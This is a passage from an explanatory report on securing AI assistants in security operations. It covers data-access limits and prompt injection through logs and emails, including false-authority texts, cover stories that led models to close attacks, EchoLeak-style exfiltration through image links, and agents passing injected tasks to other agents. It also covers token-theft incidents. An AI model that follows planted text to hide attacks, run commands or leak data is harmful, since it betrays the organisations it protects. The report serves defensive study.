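The team can measure how reduced access affects detection by running past cases through the agent with both the old and new access. The test should include many real attacks, because a sample of mostly harmless emails would provide little evidence about missed attacks. If the agent still catches all of 100 attacks, the 3/n rule suggests that it would miss at most about 3% of similar ones. If it starts missing a particular kind of attack, the team can restore access to the specific record it needs.

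### How much context is enough?

Too little access causes wrong verdicts, as it did for the Amazon agent that could read only one kind of log. But each additional data source increases the data the tool could expose, including to an attacker who gains control of it.

The most useful context is not always the most sensitive, so the conflict is often smaller than it looks. A backup system's record was enough to settle the earlier case of the 38 GB transfer, and that kind of record doesn't have to contain passwords or private messages. The same is true of the maintenance and server records that Tsegai and colleagues suggest connecting.

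The right limit also depends on the task. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from using external or untrusted emails, as Asböck (2026) describes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. This setting, which is off by default, may suit an office assistant, since anyone can send an email with hostile text. An agent that detects phishing needs to read those emails, so it needs other protections, such as having no access to anything else worth stealing.

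### Rules on what people may paste

eSentire limited GPT-4's reach mainly with a rule about data. Singh and colleagues describe four classes: Public, Internal, Confidential and Highly Confidential. Public data was freely accessible, Internal data was non-sensitive information about the organisation, and Confidential data had legal or contractual protection. Analysts could submit only the first two. They used an internal gateway, a website through which the company controlled and monitored access to OpenAI's service. The company's agreement with OpenAI required deletion after 30 days and ruled out training on the data.

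This arrangement is sensible for an assistant with no connection to internal systems, but it relied on analysts to classify each piece of text before pasting it, often in the middle of an investigation. A password in a long command is easy to overlook. The researchers later analysed ten months of queries, so a copy must have been kept elsewhere beyond the 30-day limit.

Such a rule works less well for an agent that retrieves data itself, because nobody reads each log entry before the model does. Software has to enforce the limit instead. Brockway recommends a gateway that checks each request against the type of data, the vendor's contract and the tools the agent may use.

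### Redaction, expiry, separation and local hosting

Redaction software removes sensitive details before text reaches the model. It works best when it always replaces a given detail with the same stand-in. If "user-17" signs in from two countries within an hour, the model can still detect the pattern without receiving the user's real identity. But the software can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format. If a day's logs contain 5,000 passwords and keys and it removes 99% of them, 50 still reach the model. It can also remove evidence the agent needs. If it replaces both a real sender address and a fake one that differs by a single letter, the agent cannot detect the fake.

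Time-limited access reduces the damage from a stolen credential. Brockway advises giving agents narrow permissions that expire when the task ends. For example, an agent investigating one laptop could get an hour's access to that laptop's logs. But an attacker may need only a few minutes, and expiry doesn't remove data the agent has already copied into a conversation or report. If a person has to approve every request, the agent may wait overnight for an answer, or reviewers may start approving requests without checking them.

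Keeping customers' data separate matters most for firms that monitor several customers. Each organisation in Microsoft's cloud has its own area, called a tenant, and users can share Security Copilot sessions only within a tenant. Microsoft also says that the context of one session does not carry over to another. But an analyst with access to many customers can copy details between them, and a firm that builds its own assistant could put all its customers' files in one search index. Such a firm can check for mixing by planting a different invented word in each customer's data and searching for that word while working on another customer's data.

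Separating customers' data may also prevent the tool from detecting that the same attacker is targeting several customers. The firm can reduce this risk by sharing only technical details, such as the addresses of attacking servers. It may not need to share much to judge routine alerts, since Sophos's triage system relied most on each customer's own history.

The university researchers hosted the Companion locally, which keeps data away from an outside AI vendor. Customers of a hosted product rely on the vendor's assurances. Bridewell's *Microsoft Security Copilot*, for example, reports that Microsoft staff have no access to the main database by default and that engineers need approval to access it during an incident. It also quotes Microsoft as saying that its security services are outside the scope of EU data residency requirements, which may matter to an organisation that has promised to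 keep data in the EU.

A locally hosted model can still show any authorised user anything its account can read. The organisation also has to secure the server, install updates and keep the logs itself. IBM found similar rates of security incidents with open-source models and models from outside vendors. This is only indirect evidence about local hosting, because organisations can also run open-source models in another company's cloud. But the finding fits the causes IBM identified, since a stolen key or a misconfigured connection can expose data wherever the model runs.

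## Can an attacker steer the assistant through the data it reads, and what limits still hold?

Attackers can sometimes steer an AI security tool by planting text in the logs and emails it reads. The best models of 2026 resist simple attempts, but researchers keep finding text that works. Some limits hold even after an attacker has misled the model, because other software enforces them.

### How an attacker's words end up in the evidence

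A web server's log records the page a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. A login log records the username somebody typed, whether or not that user exists. The visitor chooses this text, and a good log keeps it exactly as it arrived. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever requests a file from cloud storage also chooses the file name that appears in the log.

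A language model receives its developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log entries as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from evidence. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts text addressed to the model into one of those entries. The attacker needs no special access, because any request to a public website leaves a log entry. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

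Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, writes that an attacker could hide detections, prompt investigations of decoys, keep the agent from reaching a conclusion, or take control of its tools. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' tests, though McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, mentions a malware sample from a real attack that contained text aimed at AI-assisted analysis.

These attacks are most dangerous when the agent can change systems. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that researchers at Tenet planted error messages for agents connected to the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry and the network company Cloudflare. When a user asked an agent to review and fix the errors, the planted text could make it run malware or make harmful changes to settings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)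 describes a similar experiment where planted log data led agents to compromise the computer clusters they managed. In that experiment, cleaning the data according to its structure blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

### A test with 120 malicious logs

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often planted text changes a model's output. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three tasks: labelling a log entry as malicious or benign, summarising it, and recommending a response. Each test condition had 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and the researchers planted text in one field of each malicious entry.

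They tried four kinds of text: commands to the model to ignore its instructions, messages falsely attributed to someone in authority, text made to look like encoded data, and imitations of the system's own formatting. The imitations made the log seem to end and a finished verdict seem to follow.

The researchers also compared four set-ups. The first had no defence. The second labelled every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The other two used the same labelling, but one also removed suspicious phrases before the model saw them, and the other also restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded.

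| Defence | All attacks, average | Labels, false authority | Summaries, imitated format | Responses, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 34% |
| Labelled fields | 17.3% | 15% | 75% | 11% |
| Labelled fields, phrases removed | 13.2% | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Labelled fields, fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make all four set-ups look safer than they are, because a real attacker would use whatever works best. Text that looked encoded never worked and direct orders rarely did, which lowers the averages. For false authority and imitated formats alone, the success rate fell from about 51% with no defence to about 24% with fixed answers.

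The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the system's format rarely made it call an attack benign outright, but 96% of the summaries written without defenses omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Software that searches summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures.

Fixed answers also worked worse than labelled fields alone against false authority in the labelling task (33% compared with 15%). That gap is larger than sampling error would explain. Restricting the answers stops the model from repeating planted text to the analyst, but the text can still influence which answer the model picks.

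These results describe one small, old model reading artificial logs, and the attacker could not try again. Such findings also date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, built from earlier research, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended labelling task, but the orders never succeeded against the real model.

### Do the models of 2026 resist?

Some models resist commands planted in the data they read, at least when researchers wrote the text in advance. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the planted command in none of 160 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, ran it in 86.2%. When Shah told the models not to carry out any fixes, most stopped running the command completely, but Llama still ran it in 30% of trials.

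*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Without defences, planted text succeeded an average of 83.4% of the time across three commercial models. Combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks reduced this to 8.4%. Splitting the text across several log entries worked 76.4% of the time. A filter that checks one entry at a time gets only fragments of the text, but the model processes them together.

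A fixed set of texts is an easier test than a real attacker, who can change the wording. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared the two in a simulation of a large company's systems, where Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 triaged alerts. Fixed instructions made flash-lite close one attack, but Gemini 4 didn't close any.

Canale then used another model as the attacker. This model wrote text for a field that an intruder could control, received only the verdict, and tried again. Flash-lite closed 22% of the attacks after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 24 (17%) after one attempt and no more in the next three. Some of those four may be due to chance, because about 10% of verdicts in the test with fixed instructions changed between matched runs for other reasons.

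The successful texts gave false but plausible reasons for suspicious activity, such as maintenance. They contained no instructions, so telling the model to treat every field as data didn't help. A better defence would be to check such claims against a record the attacker cannot write to. For example, if the text mentions a maintenance ticket, software can look up whether that ticket exists and covers this machine.

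The simulated attacker could see each verdict, which an outsider normally could not. It was also conspicuous, since more than 80% of its attempts made the models call the case malicious. Still, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that even the most robust models are vulnerable to the strongest attackers it tested.

### EchoLeak

Planted text can also turn data that an assistant may read into data that an outsider receives. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to do this in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes the attack, which worked roughly like this:

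1. The attacker sent the victim an email containing text meant for Copilot.
2. Copilot retrieved the email while working for the victim and followed the planted text.
3. Its answer included a link to an image, and the link's address contained internal data.
4. The victim's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out.

The attacker's email got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, and the victim did not have to click anything. Software that removed outside links missed one way of writing them. Images could load only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

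Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so a customer monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it.

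A security assistant has to read hostile emails, so a team should restrict where its output can go as well as audit what data it can access. An analyst's interface does not need to load images or open links from a model's answer. If an agent must contact outside services, the network should allow only the ones it needs, and none that will forward a request to an address the sender chooses.

### Why the limits should sit outside the model

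An instruction such as "never disable an account without approval" is text that the model weighs against everything else it reads. A firewall that rejects requests without an approval does not process the attacker's text. Cyber Insight, a South African security firm, argues in a statement published by ITWeb that the systems around the assistant should enforce approvals and access limits. The firm sells security services, but the argument can be assessed without relying on the firm's authority.

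Canale tested this kind of limit on alert triage. Separate software gave each alert a risk score, and alerts scoring 0.9 or more bypassed the model and went to analysts. The model could close the rest only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9.

In three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks. The limits and a separate fast route for severe alerts sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which closed some of their alerts but passed at least one from each attack to analysts. Gemini 4 also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. When the adaptive attacker targeted seven of the 25 attacks, at least one alert from each still reached analysts.

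The result did not fully hold on three new simulated periods, where Gemini 4 hid four attacks. Better detection before the data reached the model also helped more than the limits did. On one simulated period, the same model kept 37% of attacks when it ran after a simpler detection system and 67% when it ran after the better one.

The risk score was a more reliable limit than the confidence rule, because a limit that relies on what the model reports about itself is only partly independent of the model. A small model that Canale had trained for triage output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped it, and it hid 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk score still kept the other 10 from being hidden, because the model had no part in calculating it.

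### A fixed list of actions

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, apply the same idea to responses. Most of them work at the security company Clone Systems, which built the system. It handles a recommendation in five steps:

1. The model chooses from a fixed list: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It also names the target.
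2. Control software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form. To block an address, for example, the target must be a valid network address.
3. The software inserts the target into a prepared command for Windows, macOS or Linux. The model never writes a command itself.
4. A small program on the affected computer accepts only approved system tools and rejects characters that could add a second command.
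5. The system records the command, the model's reason and the result.

An attacker who controls the model's answer can therefore choose a wrong action or a wrong target, but cannot invent a new kind of command. The prepared scripts need the most attention because each new one adds an action the model can take. The list could also leave out deleting files, since quarantining a file usually achieves the same thing and someone can restore it later.

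The researchers tested the system with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The model recommended 41 actions:

- For an attacker guessing passwords, it recommended blocking the attacker's address 36 times. The action and target were right each time, including for one alert with planted text.
- For an attacker running commands on a machine, it recommended stopping a process only once, and it took the target from the wrong field. The target check would have rejected it.
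- For an attacker using a stolen account, it never recommended disabling the account. It recommended blocking the attacker's address four times instead.

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the design limited the harm from both kinds of mistake. That is true of the second case, but the four blocks in the third were valid actions and would have passed every automatic check. The attacker could then have used the stolen account from another address. The system held all 41 actions for a person's approval and carried out none of them, so the exercise could not show what happens when the checks work alone. The exercise also shows that a fixed list does not help when the model fails to recommend an action.

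### What the filter caught

The same system filters the model's input and output. The input filter uses a language model to check whether a log entry only describes an attack or contains text directed at the AI. The output filter checks the answer for personal details, passwords and internal network addresses. Both filters use NeMo Guardrails, a ready-made toolkit, with little adjustment.

| | Model alone | With the filters |
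|---|---|---|
| Planted texts recognised, out of 200 | 50 (25.0%) | 189 (94.5%) |
| Harmless log lines blocked, out of 1,000 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Median delay | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The improvement is large, but the 200 texts came from public collections of requests meant to make chatbots produce harmful content, which few attackers would want from a security tool. The researchers placed the texts in log entries and disguised 50, for instance by encoding them. None used a cover story, the method that worked best in Canale's test, so the 94.5% is weak evidence of how many cover stories the filter would catch. The researchers also reported no results for the output filter.

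The delay comes from calling a language model three times, once for each filter and once for the answer. It hardly matters when a person will review the case anyway, but one machine like the researchers' would need nearly 18 hours to process 4,500 alerts a day. Using a smaller model as a first filter cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but it recognised only 58% of the planted texts. A simple program without a language model caught all 50 disguised texts instantly, but the researchers had designed it to reverse those exact disguises.

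Teams also need to decide what happens to an entry that the filter blocks. In this system, the filter returns a refusal and the main model never sees the entry. If the alert then disappears, an attacker can hide an attack by triggering the filter. A blocked alert should go straight to an analyst, since text addressed to an AI tool is good evidence of an attack.

### One wrong recommendation, check by check

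Suppose 400 employees work from home and connect through one gateway. An attacker tries to log in to another server and types the gateway's address in the username field. The model reads the record of the failed login, mistakes that address for the attacker's and recommends blocking it.

A similar mistake has happened without any language model. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in fail2ban, a program that blocks IP addresses after failed logins. An attacker could choose a username that made the program attribute the failed login to somebody else's address and block it. Replacing the model with fixed rules does not remove the problem if the rules also parse the attacker's text incorrectly.

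The recommendation to block the gateway would meet these checks:

1. The input filter finds an address in an odd place but no instruction, so it lets the entry through.
2. Blocking an address is on the fixed list.
3. The gateway's address is a valid network address.
4. The prepared command is correct and contains no forbidden characters.
5. A list of protected systems stops the action, if somebody remembered to put the gateway on it.
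6. If not, an analyst may stop it. The raw log shows that the login came from a different address, but the model's summary probably names the gateway.
7. A limit on the number of actions does not help, because this is only one.
8. If the block takes effect, it expires after 30 minutes. The mistake costs up to 200 hours of work across the 400 employees, compared with 3,200 hours if it lasted a whole eight-hour day.

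The first four checks protect against malformed or invented commands, but none of them tests whether the action is a good idea. The table shows where other errors would be stopped.

| Error | First check likely to stop it |
|---|---|
| Running a command that the attacker wrote | Fixed list of actions |
| A target with extra text attached | Check of the target's form |
| Isolating the company's login server | List of protected systems |
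| Isolating 500 laptops in an hour | Limit on the number of actions |
| Isolating the wrong laptop | A person, or the laptop's user complaining |
| Blocking an address when the stolen account is the problem | A person |
| Recommending nothing | None of these; only a review of closures would find it |

Software could also help prevent wrong targets by confirming, before it blocks an address, that the address appears in the field where the server recorded the connection's source. An attacker can put any text in the username but not in that field. This check would have stopped the gateway mistake.

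### Approvals, limits and ways to undo

When an action needs approval, the system that carries it out should enforce the requirement. The agent's account can be allowed to create requests but not to carry them out. A separate service that the agent cannot control then acts only after an authorised person has signed in and approved the request. Each approval should cover one action on one target for a short time, so that nobody can isolate a server with an approval meant for a laptop.

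The reviewer also needs evidence that the model has not processed. Summaries were the easiest output to manipulate, so an approval screen that shows only the model's summary lets the attacker influence both the recommendation and its review. Pandey and Bhujang suggest labeling each piece of text with its source field and requiring the model to cite specific fields for any benign verdict. An analyst can then discount a reassuring sentence that came from a visitor's browser.

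Koutidis and colleagues limit how many actions their system takes in each cycle and make it wait before repeating an action on the same target. Such a system also needs a daily limit, because even five actions a minute adds up to 7,200 a day. An attacker might also use up the allowance with decoys, so requests above the limit should go to a person instead of being dropped.

A list of protected systems might include login servers, remote-access gateways, backups, security sensors and emergency administrator accounts. The agent must not be able to edit the list. An intruder may well be on one of those systems, so action on them should require a person's approval rather than be forbidden.

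Temporary actions should end automatically unless someone extends them. Before making a change, the system should save the old setting, and the team should test that they can restore it. A block that ends overnight lets a patient attacker back in, so the system should alert an analyst before a block expires. Some effects cannot be reversed. For example, stopping a process can destroy unsaved work and evidence held in the computer's memory.

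### Does waiting for a person help the attacker?

An attacker can steer the assistant through the data it reads, but having people review every alert slows the response to attacks. In Canale's simulation, a system that isolated machines automatically took a median of 8.9 minutes to contain an attack, compared with 28.7 minutes when people reviewed every alert. An intruder can do a lot in those extra 20 minutes, and the organisation cannot undo a data leak. Automation also cut the number of reviews from 76 a day to 6.

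But the automatic system contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 when people reviewed everything. The model closed some attack alerts that the reviewers would have acted on. The automatic system also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity such as an engineer responding to an incident. A stricter version, which acted only at a stated confidence of 0.95, took 14 actions a day, including 1.3 mistakes. The simulation seems to assume that human reviewers respond after a delay but make no errors, which makes them look better than real analysts would be.

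The filters and checks add little delay. Koutidis and colleagues' system took 19 to 58 seconds to turn an alert into a recommendation, so most of the delay comes from waiting for a person to approve it. A team can shorten that wait by agreeing in advance who may approve what, and who takes over if that person is unavailable.

It can also let the tool take a small step immediately and leave the larger one to a person. Cyber Insight gives the example of an account that approves supplier payments and shows suspicious activity just before a payment run. Ending the current session could interrupt the attacker, but disabling the account could stop legitimate payments as well. The tool could end the session automatically and hold any new payments for 30 minutes while an analyst decides whether to disable the account. If the alert was false, someone has to sign in again and the payments go out half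 an hour late.

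## How do connected AI products create risks that none has alone?

Connecting two AI products can let an outsider do something that neither product allows by itself. For example, one product may read email from outsiders but have no access to secrets. If it can send requests to a second product that holds secrets and takes no input from outsiders, an outsider's email can influence what happens to those secrets. A team that reviewed each product separately could reasonably approve both.

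### How products connect

Most connections rely on an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. When an employee clicks "Allow" so that an AI tool can read their calendar, the calendar service issues a token under a standard called OAuth. Anyone who steals the token can usually use it too. The Hacker News' *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (2026) points out that these permissions remain in place after the employee changes their password or leaves the company.

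A plugin adds another product's functions to an AI tool, usually using a token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these connections. A company runs an MCP server that offers its product's functions, and AI applications that support the protocol can use them without custom code. The protocol's security rules are still changing, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

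Two assistants that search the same index are also connected, even if they never exchange a message, because text that one stores can turn up in the other's answers.

Finally, one agent can pass a task to another. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin exploited this. An agent read a planted instruction and passed it on as an ordinary task. The next agent accepted the request because it came from another agent, although it might have refused the same request from an outsider. Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase and the security company Rapid7, among others. The severity of the flaws ranged from 2.7 out of 10 for Rapid7's to 8 for Google's, and both companies have fixed theirs.

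### Permissions combine along a chain

In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a dangerous combination in Now Assist, a set of AI agents from the business software company ServiceNow. He gave an administrator two of the standard agents. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. His test went as follows:

1. A user who could create tickets, but not read other people's, put planted text in a ticket's description.
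2. The administrator asked the first agent to process that ticket.
3. The first agent followed the planted text and had the second agent do the part it could not do itself.
4. The second agent copied a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it.

The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so the rule that kept the user out of the restricted ticket did not stop them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. In other tests, Costello got agents to promote an ordinary user to administrator and to email records to an outside address.

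Each agent looks acceptable by itself. The first reads tickets, as designed, and the second makes changes that an administrator is entitled to make. The danger arose because agents published to the same chat assistant join the same team by default, and agents on a team can find and call one another. Costello says many administrators don't know about this link. ServiceNow told him that this was intended and clarified its documentation.

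A map of connections would have included this link only if somebody had read the agents' team settings, because no token or purchase record would show it. Putting the two agents in separate teams would have stopped the first from calling the second. Costello also recommends requiring a person's approval each time a tool would change a record or send an email. AppOmni sells software that monitors such agents, but customers can change these settings without it.

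A chain of connected AI products can read everything that any product in it can read, and can do whatever its most powerful product can do, unless some step checks whether the original requester had permission. Reviewing products one by one misses the links between them, and 20 products have 380 possible one-way links.

### How to draw the map

The map's nodes are the AI products, the data stores and the accounts they use, plus one node for the outside world. An arrow stands for each link, with a note of four things:

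- What flows along it, such as email text, log entries, verdicts or commands.
- The direction of the flow. An assistant that searches a SIEM sends a question one way and receives log entries the other way, so this counts as two links.
- The identity it uses, such as the current user's, a service account's or a shared token.
- Whether it can change anything at the other end.

The team can then search the map for dangerous paths.

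1. Mark every place where outsiders' text comes in, including mailboxes, web forms and server logs.
2. Follow the arrows from those places and mark every AI tool the text could reach. An outsider may be able to steer any of these tools.
3. List the sensitive data that flows to each marked tool, directly or through another product.
4. Follow the arrows onward from each marked tool, looking for a way out of the organisation or a powerful action, such as resetting an account.

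A path that connects outside text, sensitive data and a way to send data out could leak that data. A path from outside text to a powerful action is dangerous even if it involves no sensitive data. A spreadsheet is enough to trace these paths across a few dozen links, but a larger map needs a short program.

### A map with six nodes

Suppose a company has connected five products. A mail triage agent examines reported emails, a ticketing assistant gathers information about each case, and a SIEM assistant answers questions about the logs. The team talks in a chat tool, and an identity system controls everyone's accounts. These products are five nodes in a network, and outside email senders are the sixth.

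| Link | What flows | Identity | Can it change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside sender → mail triage agent | Email text | Anyone | No |
| 2. Mail triage agent → ticketing assistant | Summaries that quote the email | Mail agent's account | Creates tickets |
| 3. Ticketing assistant → SIEM assistant | Questions | Ticketing assistant's account | No |
| 4. SIEM assistant → ticketing assistant | Sign-in records and log entries | Account that can read all logs | Adds to tickets |
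| 5. Ticketing assistant → chat tool | Case updates | Ticketing assistant's account | Posts messages |
| 6. Chat tool → identity system | Commands to reset a sign-in | Help desk administrator | Yes, any employee's account |

Each product could pass a review on its own. The mail triage agent reads hostile text but can access only reported emails. The SIEM assistant reads sensitive logs but answers only the company's tools and staff. An outside IT supplier can read one channel in the chat tool, which seemed harmless when only people posted there.

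The dangerous path follows links 1 to 5. Text in an email reaches the ticketing assistant and leads it to query the SIEM assistant about an administrator's sign-ins. The ticketing assistant then posts the answer it receives in the channel the supplier can read. An attacker who has broken into the supplier now has the records. The search also finds a second path, through links 1, 2, 5 and 6, which ends with the identity system resetting somebody's sign-in.

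Cutting any of several links would help, but the cost in lost work differs. The table uses invented daily volumes.

| Link cut | Leak path | Reset path | Extra staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. People write the tickets for reported emails | Closed | Closed | 50 emails × 3 minutes = 150 minutes |
| 3. Analysts search the logs themselves | Closed | Open | 30 searches × 4 minutes = 120 minutes |
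| 5. Chat receives only a fixed notice | Closed | Closed | 60 updates × 30 seconds = 30 minutes |
| 6. Analysts reset sign-ins themselves | Open | Closed | 8 resets × 5 minutes = 40 minutes |

Link 5 is the best one to cut. Ordinary software would post "Ticket 4812 has changed" instead of the assistant's update, and analysts would open the ticket to read the rest. The logs also contain text from outsiders, which could reach the ticketing assistant through link 4. Cutting link 5 would also close that route, but cutting link 2 would not.

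The team loses half an hour a day, and an analyst on call at night can no longer tell from a phone whether an update is urgent. The notice could include a severity level chosen from a fixed list. An attacker might influence which level appears but could not put log entries in its place.

### Two verdicts from one source

Connected tools can also mislead an analyst without any attacker. Suppose the mail triage agent labels an email harmless in the ticket. The ticketing assistant reads that note and reports that it found no sign of a malicious email. The analyst sees two tools agree, although only one examined the email.

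In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, the agent closed 880, including 24 attacks. If a second tool with the same error rates checked those 880 independently, it would clear about 838, including 5 attacks, and flag the other 42, including the remaining 19 attacks. If the second tool instead repeated the agent's verdicts, it would clear all 880, and all 24 attacks would appear to have passed two checks.

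When the tools agree, the chance of an attack is therefore 0.6% in one case and 2.7% in the other, but the tickets would look the same. A language model may well repeat a reassuring note, since the models Liu and Gao tested often accepted false assurances that they could have disproved.

A verdict can even return to the tool that produced it. If the mail triage agent looks up similar cases in old tickets, it may treat its own past mistake as evidence.

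The remedy is to record where each claim came from. Brockway recommends that every call an agent makes to a tool carry the identity of the person or agent that delegated it, so that investigators can tell on whose authority it ran. A ticket can keep a similar record for claims:

- "The sender's domain is 11 years old. Source: domain registration record, retrieved by the mail triage agent at 09:14."
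- "No malicious email found. Source: the mail triage agent's note of 09:15."

The analyst can see immediately that the second entry adds no evidence. When several claims come from the same record, the ticketing software can group them as one source.

To get an independent second opinion, a team should hide the first tool's verdict from the second tool until the second has reached its own. This repeats some of the work, so it is worth doing mainly for severe alerts.

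### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from those accounts and then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, according to Google's security researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). The attack affected more than 700 organisations (Okta, *First Drift, now Gainsight*, 2025).

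Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, described the attack in detail. The company used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste secrets into these cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, but no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the theft.

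A map of data connections would have shown that the company behind Cloudflare's website chatbot had access to Cloudflare's support cases. Someone could then have asked whether a chatbot needed to read them all. Restricting that access would probably have stopped the attacker, though mapping it alone would not have.

Okta, which sells software for managing sign-ins, also used Drift. The attacker tried to use a stolen token to access Okta's Salesforce account but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control that prevented a breach. Okta has an interest in saying so, but the restriction is a feature of Salesforce. The comparison with Cloudflare is unusually direct because both companies faced the same attack through the same product. Okta says its controls also protected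 it two months later, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight.

According to CyberScoop, such restrictions aren't more common because somebody has to set them up by hand, often with help from every supplier involved. Okta adds that many products don't offer them. An easier alternative is an alert when a link is used from an unfamiliar address. At Cloudflare, an alert on the first login would have given the team four and a half days before the attacker copied the support cases in bulk.

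A current map would also have helped customers respond, by immediately showing them which tokens were connected to Drift. Salesloft initially indicated that only customers with a Salesforce link were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email link and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

### Klue, Vercel and Mittwald in 2026

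The theft of tokens from Klue in June 2026 resembled the Drift case. Klue gathers information about its customers' competitors and connects to the customers' sales software. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker added code to Klue's integration service on 11 June and collected customers' tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and alerted Klue the next day.

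The stolen tokens connected Klue to nine services, including Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The victims included security companies such as Huntress, Recorded Future and Tanium. Some of the stolen data came from support cases, so an organisation that had never used Klue could still have lost information it had sent to a supplier.

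A customer's map would have shown that Klue had access to its Salesforce records. It is less clear whether restricting access by address would have protected those records. FINRA says the attackers used the tokens to enter Salesforce accounts directly, and it lists suspicious addresses that a restriction could have blocked. But Klue says Salesforce reported activity from Klue's own integration service, which a restriction would normally allow. In either case, reducing the data Klue could read would have limited the loss.

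An attacker got into the hosting company Vercel through an AI tool used by one employee. According to Vercel (2026), the attack moved from the tool's maker, Context.ai, to the employee's work Google account, then to their Vercel account, and finally to settings stored by Vercel's customers. These settings can include passwords and keys, and the attacker could read any settings that customers had not marked as sensitive. Trend Micro traces the attack back to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026.

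Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Context.ai said Vercel was not a customer, so a map drawn from purchase records would have missed the link between them. A list of the apps connected to Vercel's Google accounts should have included the Context.ai app, and removing the app's access in time would probably have closed this route. Vercel's customers could not have known about the employee's tool, but they could have kept their passwords from being read by marking them as sensitive.

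In a case reported in November 2026, the faulty connector was an MCP server that the German web host Mittwald offered so that customers' AI assistants could manage their websites. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. A customer's map would have shown that the server could manage the customer's hosting account, but it would not have revealed the flaw. It could have prevented harm only if the customer had decided that the convenience was not worth the risk.

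### Building the map and keeping it current

The list of tokens is the best place to start, because it includes links that nobody reported. Few organisations seem to keep a good one. In a survey by the vendor Material Security, reported by The Hacker News, 80% of security leaders considered unmanaged OAuth permissions a significant or critical risk. Yet 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale, and another 33% used manual methods such as spreadsheets. Material Security may benefit from making the gap look large, but the Vercel case shows that an overlooked permission can cause harm.

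Products that hold many tokens deserve attention first. Klue's tokens gave access to nine services. Another example is OpenCode Console, which manages programmers' keys to AI services. After an attack in October 2026, some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

Network and audit logs can reveal more links, such as a laptop that regularly contacts an unknown MCP server. They work less well when two outside suppliers exchange data directly, because the traffic never crosses the organisation's network. Cloudflare admits these logs are hard to capture but says security teams must have them.

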